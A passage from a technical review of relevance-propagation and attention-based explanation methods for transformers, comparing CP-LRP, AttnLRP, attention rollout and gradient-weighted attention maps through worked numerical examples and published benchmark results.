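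Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP, but their maps still did not add up to the logit. On five newer architectures, the relevance that reached the pixels was between 13 and 77 per cent of the logit, mainly because of the γ-rule in the layers that first process the image. A viewer could not have noticed this shortfall from the maps. Nishankar and colleagues also ran AttnLRP on these architectures without rules for some layers, and on four of the five the relevance summed to zero. The highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80 to 93 per cent of images.

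How much this matters depends on how someone uses the map. A reader who wants to say that a word supplied a tenth of the score needs relevance that adds up to the score, or at least a figure for what is missing. Saying that one word mattered more than another requires only the right proportions, which conservation does not guarantee. For example, CP-LRP's total is correct in the small head because the rule assigns zero to the query and keys by definition.

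### Credit for choosing where to attend

The omission matters most when one word determines where a head attends and another supplies the content. For example, a date in a question about a long article may lead a head to the sentence containing the answer. The date acts through the query, and the answer through the value. CP-LRP assigns the date no relevance for its effect on that head's attention weights, although the date may still receive relevance if its content passes through values elsewhere. CP-LRP also cannot be used to study the query and key matrices, because no relevance reaches them.

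Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest. They asked LLaMA 2-7b how high the 1922 expedition climbed, then used both methods to explain its prediction of the first digit after "8,". AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the token with the correct answer. CP-LRP concentrated relevance on the marker that opens the text and also highlighted words such as "Context" and "attracts". This is one example, chosen by AttnLRP's inventors, and the AttnLRP map seems better mainly because it marks what a person would mark. That makes it more plausible, but the model may have depended on the opening marker.

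A weakness of AttnLRP's measure of the choice is that it relies on the slope of the softmax at the actual scores. In the small head, setting the first score to zero would make the weights equal and raise the output from 2.5 to 3, so the score's true effect, compared with zero, is −0.5. The slope times the score is −0.412, which is fairly close, but AttnLRP reports half of that.

The approximation gets much worse when attention is more concentrated. If the first key is ln 99, its token gets 99 per cent of the weight and the output is 2.02. Setting the score to zero would again raise the output to 3, so the true effect is −0.98. But the softmax is now almost flat, and the slope times the score is only −0.09. AttnLRP would report −0.045. The attention score gets less relevance than before, even though the head now puts almost all its weight on one token. Achtibat and colleagues describe this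 problem as a vanishing gradient, and point out that in attention half of the relevance still flows back through the values.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the slope may also mislead when the scores are large but similar. Two scores of 5 give equal weights, so with values of 2 and 4 the output is 3. Setting the first score to zero would move nearly all the weight to the second token and raise the output to 3.99. The first score's true effect is therefore −0.99, but the slope times the score is −2.5. AttnLRP's half of that, −1.25, is still too large in magnitude.

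They also suspect a second error. The softmax produces weights even when the scores are uniform, and they think LRP then spreads relevance over inputs that supplied no evidence. This criticism applies more to the unstable rules that distribute the bias than to AttnLRP, whose formula multiplies by the score and so assigns no relevance to a score of zero.

Neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP is clearly better across models. Arras and colleagues found AttnLRP more accurate on BERT and Llama 3 and CP-LRP more accurate on GPT-2, but could not explain why. Achtibat and colleagues, who proposed AttnLRP, advise against passing relevance through the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, because it makes little difference there.

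### The order of multiplication

The equal split has another problem, unrelated to the softmax. You et al. tested AttnLRP for implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function should have the same explanations. Sundararajan et al. proposed this requirement in 2017 and showed that LRP could violate it when a network's ReLUs were rearranged. You et al. found a counterexample that needs only multiplication.

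With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the function x₁x₂x₃ outputs 24, and the relevance of that output is also 24. If a program computes the function as (x₁x₂)x₃ and splits relevance equally at each multiplication, x₃ receives 12 and the product x₁x₂ receives 12, which is then split between x₁ and x₂. The relevances of the three inputs are therefore 6, 6 and 12. A program that computes x₁(x₂x₃) produces the same output, but the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. In both programs, setting any one input to zero would reduce the output by 24.

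Each step splits the relevance equally, but the factor multiplied last gets twice as much as each of the others. If the software treated the multiplication as one operation, Achtibat and colleagues' rule for a product of N factors would give 8 to each input. The two unequal answers come from applying the rule twice.

This can matter in real models because some transformers use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. A program can then compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). Both give the same result, but Q(KᵀV) takes much less computation for long inputs. With 196 tokens and vectors of length 32, the intermediate matrix QKᵀ has 38,416 entries, while KᵀV has 1,024. A programmer might therefore switch from one to the other purely for speed.

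Switching from (QKᵀ)V to Q(KᵀV) would change an AttnLRP map. With (QKᵀ)V, half of the relevance goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. With Q(KᵀV), half goes to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values. The keys and values come from the tokens that a head attends to, so the share of relevance going to those tokens falls from three quarters to a half.

You and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and treated each pixel as a token. Their two linear-attention networks shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, and both classified 85 per cent of the digits correctly. For each image, they measured the correlation between the AttnLRP maps of the two networks. The average was 0.79, where identical maps would give 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that averages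 slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave identical maps, because it depends only on the function. (It still agreed poorly with leave-one-out scores, so passing this test does not make a method faithful.)

The networks were small and not very accurate, so the exact figure is weak evidence about large models. But the result shows that part of an AttnLRP map can come from a programmer's choice that has no effect on any prediction. Two different computations may still deserve different explanations, since LRP is supposed to describe how a network computes its output. That argument is reasonable when the intermediate steps mean something, such as which tokens a head attended to, but less convincing when the computations differ only in where the brackets go.

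In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two products, so a program cannot regroup them in this way. You et al. say only that ordinary attention may have the same weakness. A program can move fixed matrices without changing any token's relevance, at least under the ε-rule. For example, it can apply the value matrix before or after the weighted average.

In the ordinary head, an attention score's relevance can also change when the attention weights do not. Adding 1 to both keys of the small head raises both scores by 1, and the softmax returns the same weights. But AttnLRP multiplies by the scores, so the first score's relevance changes from −0.206 to −0.394, and the second's from 0 to 0.188. If the added 1 is a bias in the layer that produces the keys, AttnLRP assigns the difference to that bias. The tokens' relevance stays the same, so the map does not change. The relevance of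 a single attention score or key is therefore hard to interpret.

CP-LRP avoids the problem with the three factors as long as everyone agrees which factor is the value, since that factor receives all the relevance in either order. But its result can also depend on how layers are grouped. Once the attention weights are treated as constant, one can merge them with the value matrix into a single linear layer, or keep two layers and apply LRP to each. The ε-rule gives the same result either way, but *Playing the network backward* points out that rules which treat positive and negative contributions separately do not.

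Suppose the first value in the small head, 2, is the sum of contributions 3 and −1 from its token, and the second value, 4, comes from a single contribution. With two layers, the z⁺-rule gives the tokens 1.5 and 1.0, as before. With one merged layer, it divides the same total of 2.5 in proportion to the positive contributions alone, 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the tokens get 1.73 and 0.77.

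As a remedy, You and colleagues suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single units. They compare this with image networks, where merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it removed a similar dependence on implementation. They do not work out a rule for such a block and say they are not offering a solution.

The small head illustrates what a block rule might do. We can apply the Shapley calculation to the whole head, treating the attention scores as one input, the values as another, and any absent input as zero. With the values alone, the weights are equal and the output is 3. With both inputs, the output is 2.5, and without the values it is 0. If the values are added first, they contribute 3 and the scores contribute −0.5. If the scores are added first, they contribute 0 and the values contribute 2.5. Averaged over the two orders, the scores get −0.25 and the values get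 2.75.

These numbers add up to 2.5 without a bias term, and the scores still get a negative share for directing attention to the smaller value. For this head, a rule can therefore conserve relevance and also give credit for the choice of tokens. The two goals conflict when a method divides the head into separate steps. A full rule would still have to divide the scores' share among the queries and keys, and it would need extra calculations for every head. Its results would also depend on treating equal attention as the neutral starting point.

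Lee and Millan Arias argue for smaller units instead, the elementary operations of DynamicLRP, because designers can invent any number of larger modules, and each new one would need its own rule. But if a program follows the recorded operations one by one, its result depends on the order in which someone wrote them. With an equal split, it would divide relevance differently for (x₁x₂)x₃ and x₁(x₂x₃).

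## Normalisation, gating, skip connections and token positions

Relevance passes from the logit back to the words through normalisation layers, skip connections and feed-forward layers as well as attention heads, and the propagation rules also have to account for token positions. In some experiments, the rules for these other parts made more difference than the attention rules.

### Normalisation

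LayerNorm, the normalisation in the original transformer, takes the vector x of one token, subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here Var(x) is the variance of the numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, separate from the stabiliser in the ε-rule. The layer then multiplies each result by a learned weight and adds a learned bias, and the rule for linear layers can handle both steps. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides by √(mean(x²) + ε) without subtracting the mean.

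Ali and colleagues proved that Gradient × Input loses almost all the relevance at this step:

total relevance of the inputs = [1 − Var(x) / (Var(x) + ε)] × total relevance of the outputs

With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, only one millionth of the relevance passes through normalisation. This is because the Gradient × Input total measures how much the output grows when all inputs grow in proportion, and normalisation cancels that growth.

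For example, a vector with the numbers 1 and 7 has a mean square of 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and outputs 0.2 and 1.4. Let the score be their sum, 1.6. Increasing the 7 also increases the divisor, so the first output falls by more than the second rises, and the score falls slightly. Gradient × Input assigns 0.168 to the 1 and −0.168 to the 7. These values sum to zero, so this token would look irrelevant on a map although it supplied the whole score.

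Ali and colleagues solve this problem by treating the divisor as a constant, here 5. RMSNorm then only rescales each number, so relevance passes back unchanged, with 0.2 going to the input 1 and 1.4 to the input 7. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but that step is linear, so the ε-rule applies. A programmer only has to exclude the divisor when computing derivatives, as with the attention weights in CP-LRP.

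The remedy leaves out each number's effect on the divisor. Removing the 7 would reduce the divisor to about 0.71 and the score to 1.41, a drop of only 0.19, although the 7's relevance is 1.4. In a vector of 2,048 numbers of similar size, a single number hardly affects the divisor, but an unusually large number can still change it noticeably.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion with zero as the reference point, but the derivation adds little support for the rule. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000. For an input of 1 and an actual divisor of 1, the expansion gives 1,000, so the leftover term must be −999 to reach the true output of 1. They assign this leftover to the same input, which makes the total correct however poor the approximation is.

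This rule is also not the only one that conserves relevance. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an earlier method by Voita and colleagues expands at the actual input and spreads the missing relevance evenly. In the example 1.6 is missing, so each number gets 0.8 on top of its Gradient × Input score, which makes 0.968 for the 1 and 0.632 for the 7. The total is correct, but the 1 gets more relevance than the 7 although it supplied only an eighth of the score.

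The constant divisor is now the usual choice. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) includes it among its rules for transformers, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its transformer rules from AttnLRP, which also uses it.

The evidence for it goes back to 2022, when Ali and colleagues tested their two repairs separately. In one test, they blanked out every word of a film review, put the words back in order of relevance and recorded the probability of the correct class. The area under this curve is the activation score. In a pruning test, they removed the least relevant words first and measured how far the logits moved. The results for SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, were:

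| Method | Activation score (higher is better) | Pruning error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | 3.97 |
| Gradient × Input | .847 | 2.10 |
| With the attention rule only | .855 | 2.02 |
| With the normalisation rule only | .907 | 1.78 |
| With both rules | .908 | 1.56 |

Normalisation clearly mattered more than attention here. The normalisation rule alone raised the activation score on all nine datasets, which also included tweets, digits and molecules, while the attention rule alone lowered it on two. Adding the attention rule to the normalisation rule improved the score on every dataset, but by at most .015. The attention rule did better on pruning error. On SST-2, it reduced the error by a further 0.22 with the normalisation rule already in place. These tests used CP-LRP's attention rule, so they don't measure the value of passing relevance to queries and keys.

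### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a part's result to its input. Because addition is linear, the ε-rule divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms. The shares add up to the relevance being divided, but each can be far larger than it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, give an example in which one branch carries eᵃ and the other 1 − eᵃ. With a = 10, the branches carry about 22,026 and −22,025, which sum to 1. If that sum has a relevance of 1, each branch's relevance equals the value it carries.

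Linear layers can produce the same near-cancellation, but skip connections can also spread it across tokens. If the branch is a feed-forward layer, both shares return to the same token and largely cancel. If it is an attention layer, the 22,026 stays with the token and the −22,025 goes to the tokens the heads attended to. A map could then show one word in deep red and others in deep blue, even though the score is only 1.

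Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the branches. If Rᵤ and Rᵥ are the branches' total relevances and R is the relevance to be divided, then

new total for branch u = R · |Rᵤ| / (|Rᵤ| + |Rᵥ|)

and likewise for v. Every score inside a branch changes by the same factor. In the example, each branch ends up with about 0.5.

The new scores are small and still add up to 1, but both are now positive, even though one branch lowered the sum. When each branch is a single number, this method is the same as the division by absolute size that Lee and Millan Arias propose, which has the same fault. In longer vectors, when a branch's total changes sign, all its scores do too, so evidence for the answer becomes evidence against it. Arras and colleagues object that such a step enforces conservation artificially. However, Chefer and colleagues use these scores to weight attention maps rather than displaying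 them directly.

Whether LRP needs this correction depends on the other rules. Suppose the branches carry 1 and −0.999, which sum to 0.001. If relevance is the activation times an altered derivative of ordinary size, say 1, the sum has a relevance of only 0.001, and the branches get 1 and −0.999. They get 1,000 and −999 only if a rule nearer the output has already given the sum a relevance of 1. Methods that force all relevance through the softmax can do this, and Achtibat and colleagues list Chefer and colleagues' method among them. Some of the instability may therefore have come from the softmax. AttnLRP handles additions with the plain ε-rule, and its relevance stayed small on LLaMA 2-7b.

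### Gated feed-forward layers and expert routing

Arras and colleagues report that Ali and colleagues' program was among the early LRP programs that skipped the feed-forward layers. The SST-2 results therefore come from an incomplete version of LRP.

Newer models also have more complicated feed-forward layers. LLaMA 2 multiplies two versions of a token's vector before the final matrix:

h = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

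W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and SiLU is an activation function similar to GELU. The output of SiLU acts as a gate that controls how much of W₂x gets through.

Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies another factor of 4, and the product, 2, has a relevance of 2. Gradient × Input would give 2 to each factor, doubling the total. Treating the gate as a constant avoids this by giving 0 to the gate and 2 to the other factor. AttnLRP instead gives 1 to each, and the gate's share then passes unchanged through SiLU. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to these layers by holding the gate constant.

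Both remedies conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer one over the other. Researchers also don't apply one principle throughout. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, for example, list equal shares for gates alongside constant attention weights. A gate's two factors come from the same token, so the choice at first changes which numbers in that token's vector get the relevance, without moving any between words. Different heads and earlier layers supplied those numbers, so the choice can still change which words gain or lose relevance further back.

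Some models also have several alternative feed-forward layers, called experts. In Mistral's Mixtral 8x7b, a small router scores the experts for each token, keeps the highest-scoring ones and turns their scores into weights with a softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. AttnLRP treats this sum much like attention. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the expert's output, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax rule, where a bias term can absorb some of it. The extended CP-LRP holds the router's weights constant.

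Neither method measures the effect of choosing these experts rather than others. An expert that the router did not select contributes nothing to the output and gets no relevance, even if the router would have selected it for a slightly different word.

Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP everywhere and replaced its rules one group at a time:

| Rules | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions |
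|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Also in gated units | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in routing | – | – | 0.96 |

The LLaMA columns measure faithfulness, or how much more the output degrades when the most relevant tokens are removed first than when the least relevant are. The gating rule improved these scores about as much as the attention rule. The Mixtral column gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token was part of the answer in the text. The gating and routing rules together raised this share by 26 percentage points, and the attention rule raised it by 20. This share measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model may also have depended on other words. The order in which the rules were replaced may have affected each rule's apparent contribution.

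### Token positions

A transformer gets its information about word order from a positional encoding, a set of numbers that depends on each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods leave out the relevance that belongs to this encoding. They propose to explain a prediction in terms of token-position pairs.

The simplest encodings add a position vector P to the token's embedding E before the first layer. The ε-rule then divides the relevance of the sum:

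R(P) = P · R(E + P) / (E + P + ε)

If one number in the embedding is 3 and the position adds 1, a relevance of 4 at the sum is split into 3 for the embedding and 1 for the position. A map that reports only the embedding's share leaves out the position's 1. Bakish and colleagues put the positional share at 17, 22 and 9 per cent of the total relevance in the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, an image transformer.

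Some earlier maps kept this share. When Ali and colleagues checked conservation, they summed the relevance of E + P, which already includes the position. A program loses the share when it propagates relevance past this sum to the embedding alone or, in image models, to the pixels, as Achtibat and colleagues did.

Bakish and colleagues give rules for four kinds of encoding:

- **Learned encodings** are trained vectors, one for each position, and the addition rule applies directly.
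- **Sinusoidal encodings**, which the original transformer used, come from sine and cosine functions of the position. The method treats the resulting numbers as a fixed table of vectors and applies the same rule, so it need not pass relevance through the functions.
- **Rotary encodings**, common in language models such as Llama, rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. This happens in every layer. The position gets half of the relevance of the rotated query and half of that of the rotated key.
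- **ALiBi** adds a term to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The addition rule gives this term its share, then divides the share between the two positions.

The rotary rule works only with methods such as AttnLRP that pass relevance to queries and keys. A rotation is a fixed linear step, so earlier methods pass all its relevance on to the token's vector and the total is preserved. The rotary rule instead takes out half of this relevance at each layer and credits it directly to the token at that position. Under the earlier methods, that half would have continued through the lower layers and might have reached different words.

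It is also doubtful that the rotary score isolates the effect of position. A rotation by an angle of zero leaves a query unchanged, but the rule would still give the rotation half the query's relevance. A high score may therefore mean only that the query or key mattered. The ALiBi rule's scores depend on the tokens' absolute positions, although ALiBi itself uses only the distance between them. For tokens at positions 1,000 and 999, the rule divides by a distance of 1, so each position gets a score about a thousand times as large as the relevance being divided. Positions 2 and 1 are the same distance apart but would get much smaller scores. None of the models in the experiments used ALiBi.

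To show that earlier rules can fail completely, Bakish and colleagues build a small attention layer whose queries and keys are zero and whose values are all the same constant. Its attention scores depend only on the positions, and the earlier rules give every token zero relevance. But the example leaves out the softmax, which would make the weights add up to 1. The output would then equal the constant whatever the positions were, and a map of zeros would be correct.

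The measured gains are mostly modest. On film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, the activation score rose from .779 with AttnLRP to .796, and the error in the logits fell from 7.63 to 6.52. With LLaMA 3-8B, the activation score rose from .365 to .377 on multiple-choice questions and from .559 to .562 on next-word prediction. With Tiny-LLaMA, a smaller model, the pruning error rose from 4.03 to 4.08.

In DeiT, hiding the least relevant patches first did less damage with the new maps than with AttnLRP, by an average of 4 points for the predicted class. Hiding the most relevant patches first also did less damage than with AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, although a better map should do more. The new maps overlapped better with the outlines of objects, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. This makes them more plausible but doesn't show that they better reflect what the model used, since a classifier need not use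 the whole object.

Some of the improvement may come from how Bakish and colleagues add up the scores. They keep the positional relevance of each layer separate and count only positive values. When they dropped this step for LLaMA 2-7B, the activation score fell to .759, below AttnLRP's. Their tables do not include AttnLRP with the same filter, a comparison that would help separate the effect of the positional rules from that of the filter.

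The filter also undoes the conservation that the rules were meant to restore. If an embedding contributes 3 and its position contributes −1, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the shares are 3 and −1, but the final map shows only the 3. A reader cannot see that the position counted against the answer, and the word appears to have contributed more than the word and its position did together.

| Component | Rule | What is lost or assumed |
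|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Treat the divisor as a constant | Ignores each number's influence on the divisor |
| Skip connection | Divide in proportion to the two terms | Shares can be huge when the terms nearly cancel |
| Skip connection, rescaled | Divide by the absolute size of each branch's total | Can turn evidence against the answer into evidence for it |
| Gated unit, constant gate | Give everything to the other factor | The gate gets no credit |
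| Gated unit, AttnLRP | Give half to each factor | Assumes that both factors deserve equal credit |
| Expert routing, AttnLRP | Halve each product, then apply the softmax rule | The bias term absorbs relevance; rejected experts get none |
| Added position vector | Divide in proportion to embedding and position | A map of the embedding alone loses the positional share |
| Rotary encoding | Give the rotation half of the query's and key's relevance | Cannot separate the position from the query or key |
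| ALiBi | Divide between score and distance term, then between positions | Depends on absolute positions, which ALiBi does not use |

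## Scoring attention heads and merging their attention maps

A transformer computes attention maps anyway, so obtaining them doesn't require the rules that LRP needs for every part of the model. Each row of a map also looks like an explanation, because it lists tokens with a weight for each. Many researchers have therefore displayed attention maps directly, or merged the maps of all heads and layers into one. Some merging methods use relevance from LRP.

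### The dispute over raw attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights are mostly not faithful explanations of a model's output. Their main networks were LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then averaged the resulting vectors with a single set of attention weights. One network scored a film review 0.01, which is clearly negative, and its attention map highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for very different attention weights that would produce the same score, and found a set that highlighted "was". Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

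They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where moving the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few telltale words determine it.

Attention weights also agreed poorly with leave-one-out scores. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was about 0.3 on film reviews and 0.14 or less on newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the LSTM mixes information about the surrounding words into the vector at each position before the model computes attention, so the weight at the position of "waste" doesn't apply to that word alone. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlations were much higher.

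Another reason weights can change without consequence is that they affect the output only as far as the values differ. If both values in the small attention head from the earlier example were 3, any pair of weights would give an output of 3.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A network learns the parameters that compute these weights together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. It is also unsurprising that many weightings of a 179-word review, the average length in one dataset, lead to the same single number.

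Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention weights usually could not change as much as in the search by hand before the predictions diverged. On IMDb film reviews, such a model scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.902 for the original. They then fed both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the copy's weights.

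The original weights therefore do pick out words that are informative for the task, but the original model may still have reached its prediction in some other way. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their copies should worry anyone who wants a faithful one. They also found that attention hardly helps some models. On news articles, the model scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones.

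The dispute remains unsettled. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, agree with Bibal and colleagues that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extend the question to models that generate text. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which increased the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, there were signs of harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and gains and losses cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Yet the tokens themselves could matter, since replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B usually did more damage than replacing the same number of content words.

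This is some evidence that the amount of attention a token receives is a poor guide to its importance. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while the benefits were missing at distances of 40 to 90, which weakens the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because these models had not been trained to work with the altered weights.

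### Attention rollout

Those LSTMs had a single attention layer, but transformers stack several. By the sixth layer, each token's vector is already a mixture of many tokens, so an attention map from that layer links mixtures rather than words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the attention weights back to the input.

Rollout first averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer into one matrix W. The skip connection also carries each token's own vector forward, and rollout assumes that it counts as much as attention does:

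A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrices A of successive layers gives the map.

Suppose a model with two layers reads "Dull film" and takes its answer from the last token. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In each cell below, the first number is the weight on "Dull" and the second the weight on "film":

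| Row | W₁ | A₁ | W₂ | A₂ | A₂A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "film" | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.44, 0.56 |

Information from "Dull" can reach the last position in two ways. It can move there in the second layer, with a weight of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, or move there in the first layer and stay, with a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Rollout adds these weights and gives "Dull" 0.44. The second layer's attention map alone gives it 0.6.

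Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and compared the effects with each map. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout through all six layers and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. However, it was 0.69 for the first layer's raw attention, so on this task multiplying the layers' attention gained little over choosing a better layer. On a sentiment model, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

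One defect of rollout is that its map doesn't depend on which output is being explained. For "Dull film", it gives 0.44 and 0.56 whether we are explaining the model's high score for "negative" or its score for "positive".

Rollout also ignores the values and the feed-forward layers. If the value vectors of "Dull" were zero in both layers, attention would carry nothing from that word, but its score would still be 0.44. A feed-forward layer could also erase what attention had brought in. If one head supplies evidence for an answer and another supplies equal evidence against it, rollout adds up their weights even though their effects cancel. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the multiplied matrices encode, not for what happens to the model's vectors.

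Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout gives early tokens too much weight in models that generate text, because every later token can see them. If the example had twelve layers like the second, "film" would keep 0.7 to the power of 12, or about 1.4 per cent, and "Dull" would get the rest only because it comes first. They recommended correcting for this before using rollout on such models.

### Weighting each head by gradient and relevance

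Chefer and colleagues kept the multiplication but changed what goes into it. Their method, from the same 2020 paper as the rescaled skip connections, works as follows:

1. Choose a class and run LRP back from it, stopping at the attention maps, so that every attention weight in every head has a relevance R.
2. Compute the gradient ∇A, the derivative of the class's output with respect to each attention weight.
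3. Multiply R and ∇A entry by entry.
4. Set negative products to zero.
5. Average over the heads of each layer.
6. Add the identity matrix for the skip connection.
7. Multiply the matrices of all layers and read off the row of the classification token.

In symbols, the matrix for one layer is

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ⁺ sets negative numbers to zero. Since R and ∇A depend on the chosen class, so does the map. They also depend on the values and on all the layers between the attention map and the output, which repairs rollout's second defect at least in part.

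The version of LRP used in the first step divides relevance only among positive contributions, so it loses some evidence against the class. Relevance is a share of the score, but multiplying it by the gradient gives a quantity without a clear unit. If an attention weight's relevance and gradient are both negative, their product is positive and counts in favour of the class.

Discarding negative products can also change the balance between heads. If one head's product for a word is 0.4 and another's is −0.3, their average is 0.05, but the method sets the negative product to zero and gets 0.2. After averaging, the map no longer shows which head was responsible. The identity matrix gives every skip connection a weight of 1, regardless of how much it carried.

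The final multiplication counts some effects twice. The gradient and relevance in a lower layer already reflect how its information passed through the layers above, so multiplying by those layers' matrices weights the same paths again.

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) dropped LRP from the method. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, they replaced R with the attention weight itself, so the third step becomes Gradient × Input applied to the attention weights. The new version needs only the attention maps and their gradients, whereas LRP needed custom code for every layer. They also extended the method to models in which text attends to images and vice versa.

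Both papers include perturbation tests of the image transformer ViT-Base on the ImageNet validation set. Chefer and colleagues blanked out between 10 and 90 per cent of each image in order of the map's scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The results for the predicted class were:

| Map | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
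|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Attention rollout | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| LRP with the z⁺-rule | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| LRP, last layer's attention map only | 50.5 | 19.6 |
| Gradient × relevance, merged (2020) | 54.2 | 17.0 |
| Gradient × attention, merged (2021) | 54.6 | 17.3 |

The 2020 method outperformed all earlier methods and also matched human annotations better. But its lead over rollout was small, considering that rollout gives the same map for every class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, which may be why a map of whatever the model attended to does well. In the 2020 paper, using only the last layer, without any multiplication, gave 52.4 and 18.0, so most of the performance came from that layer.

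LRP with the z⁺-rule did very badly. Its two scores are almost equal, so removing the "most relevant" pixels hurt the model barely more than removing the "least relevant" ones. This result predates CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

The 2020 and 2021 versions each do slightly better on one of the two tests. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that their version of LRP added almost nothing once the formula included the gradient. It does not show how a map made entirely by LRP with better rules would compare.

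In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) question the removal of negative numbers and keep the sign of every gradient in the 2021 formula. On photographs of two animals, the chosen animal came out positive and the other negative, with less noise in the background. On photographs of a single object, the signed maps often failed to cover the object and didn't look right until Cui and colleagues added a second class for contrast. They suspect that poor-looking maps like these led earlier researchers to keep only positive gradients. If so, those researchers made the choice because the resulting maps looked more plausible. The evidence from Cui and colleagues also comes mostly from looking at example images.

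Multiplying the maps is also incorrect when the signs are kept, because two negative entries in successive layers multiply to a positive one. Two steps that each count against a class can then appear to support it together.

### How LRP scores a whole head

LRP can also rank attention heads. A head's relevance is the sum of the relevance that LRP assigns to the numbers in its output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used this in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* to find which heads matter for translation. They propagated relevance from the highest logit at each step of the translation back to the encoder (the half of the model that reads the source sentence), divided each head's relevance by the total for its layer, and averaged over a set of sentences.

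Because of that division, scores are comparable only within a layer. Heads with relevances of 6, 3 and 1 in one layer get the same scores as heads with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in another, even if the second layer passed nearly everything through its skip connection. Summing can also give a low score to a head with large relevances, since 5 at one word and −5 at another add up to zero.

Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. The encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers, and in every layer LRP singled out a few as much more important than the rest. By examining the attention maps of these heads, they identified three kinds:

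- **Positional heads** put their largest weight on the word immediately before or after at least 90 per cent of the time.
- **Syntactic heads** link words that stand in a grammatical relation. In a model trained on film subtitles, one head pointed from verbs to their subjects with 77 per cent accuracy, while always guessing the most common distance would have achieved 45 per cent. For adjectives and their nouns, the best heads hardly beat such guessing.
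- **A rare-word head** in the first layer points to the least frequent words of a sentence. In the subtitle model it chose the rarest word in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

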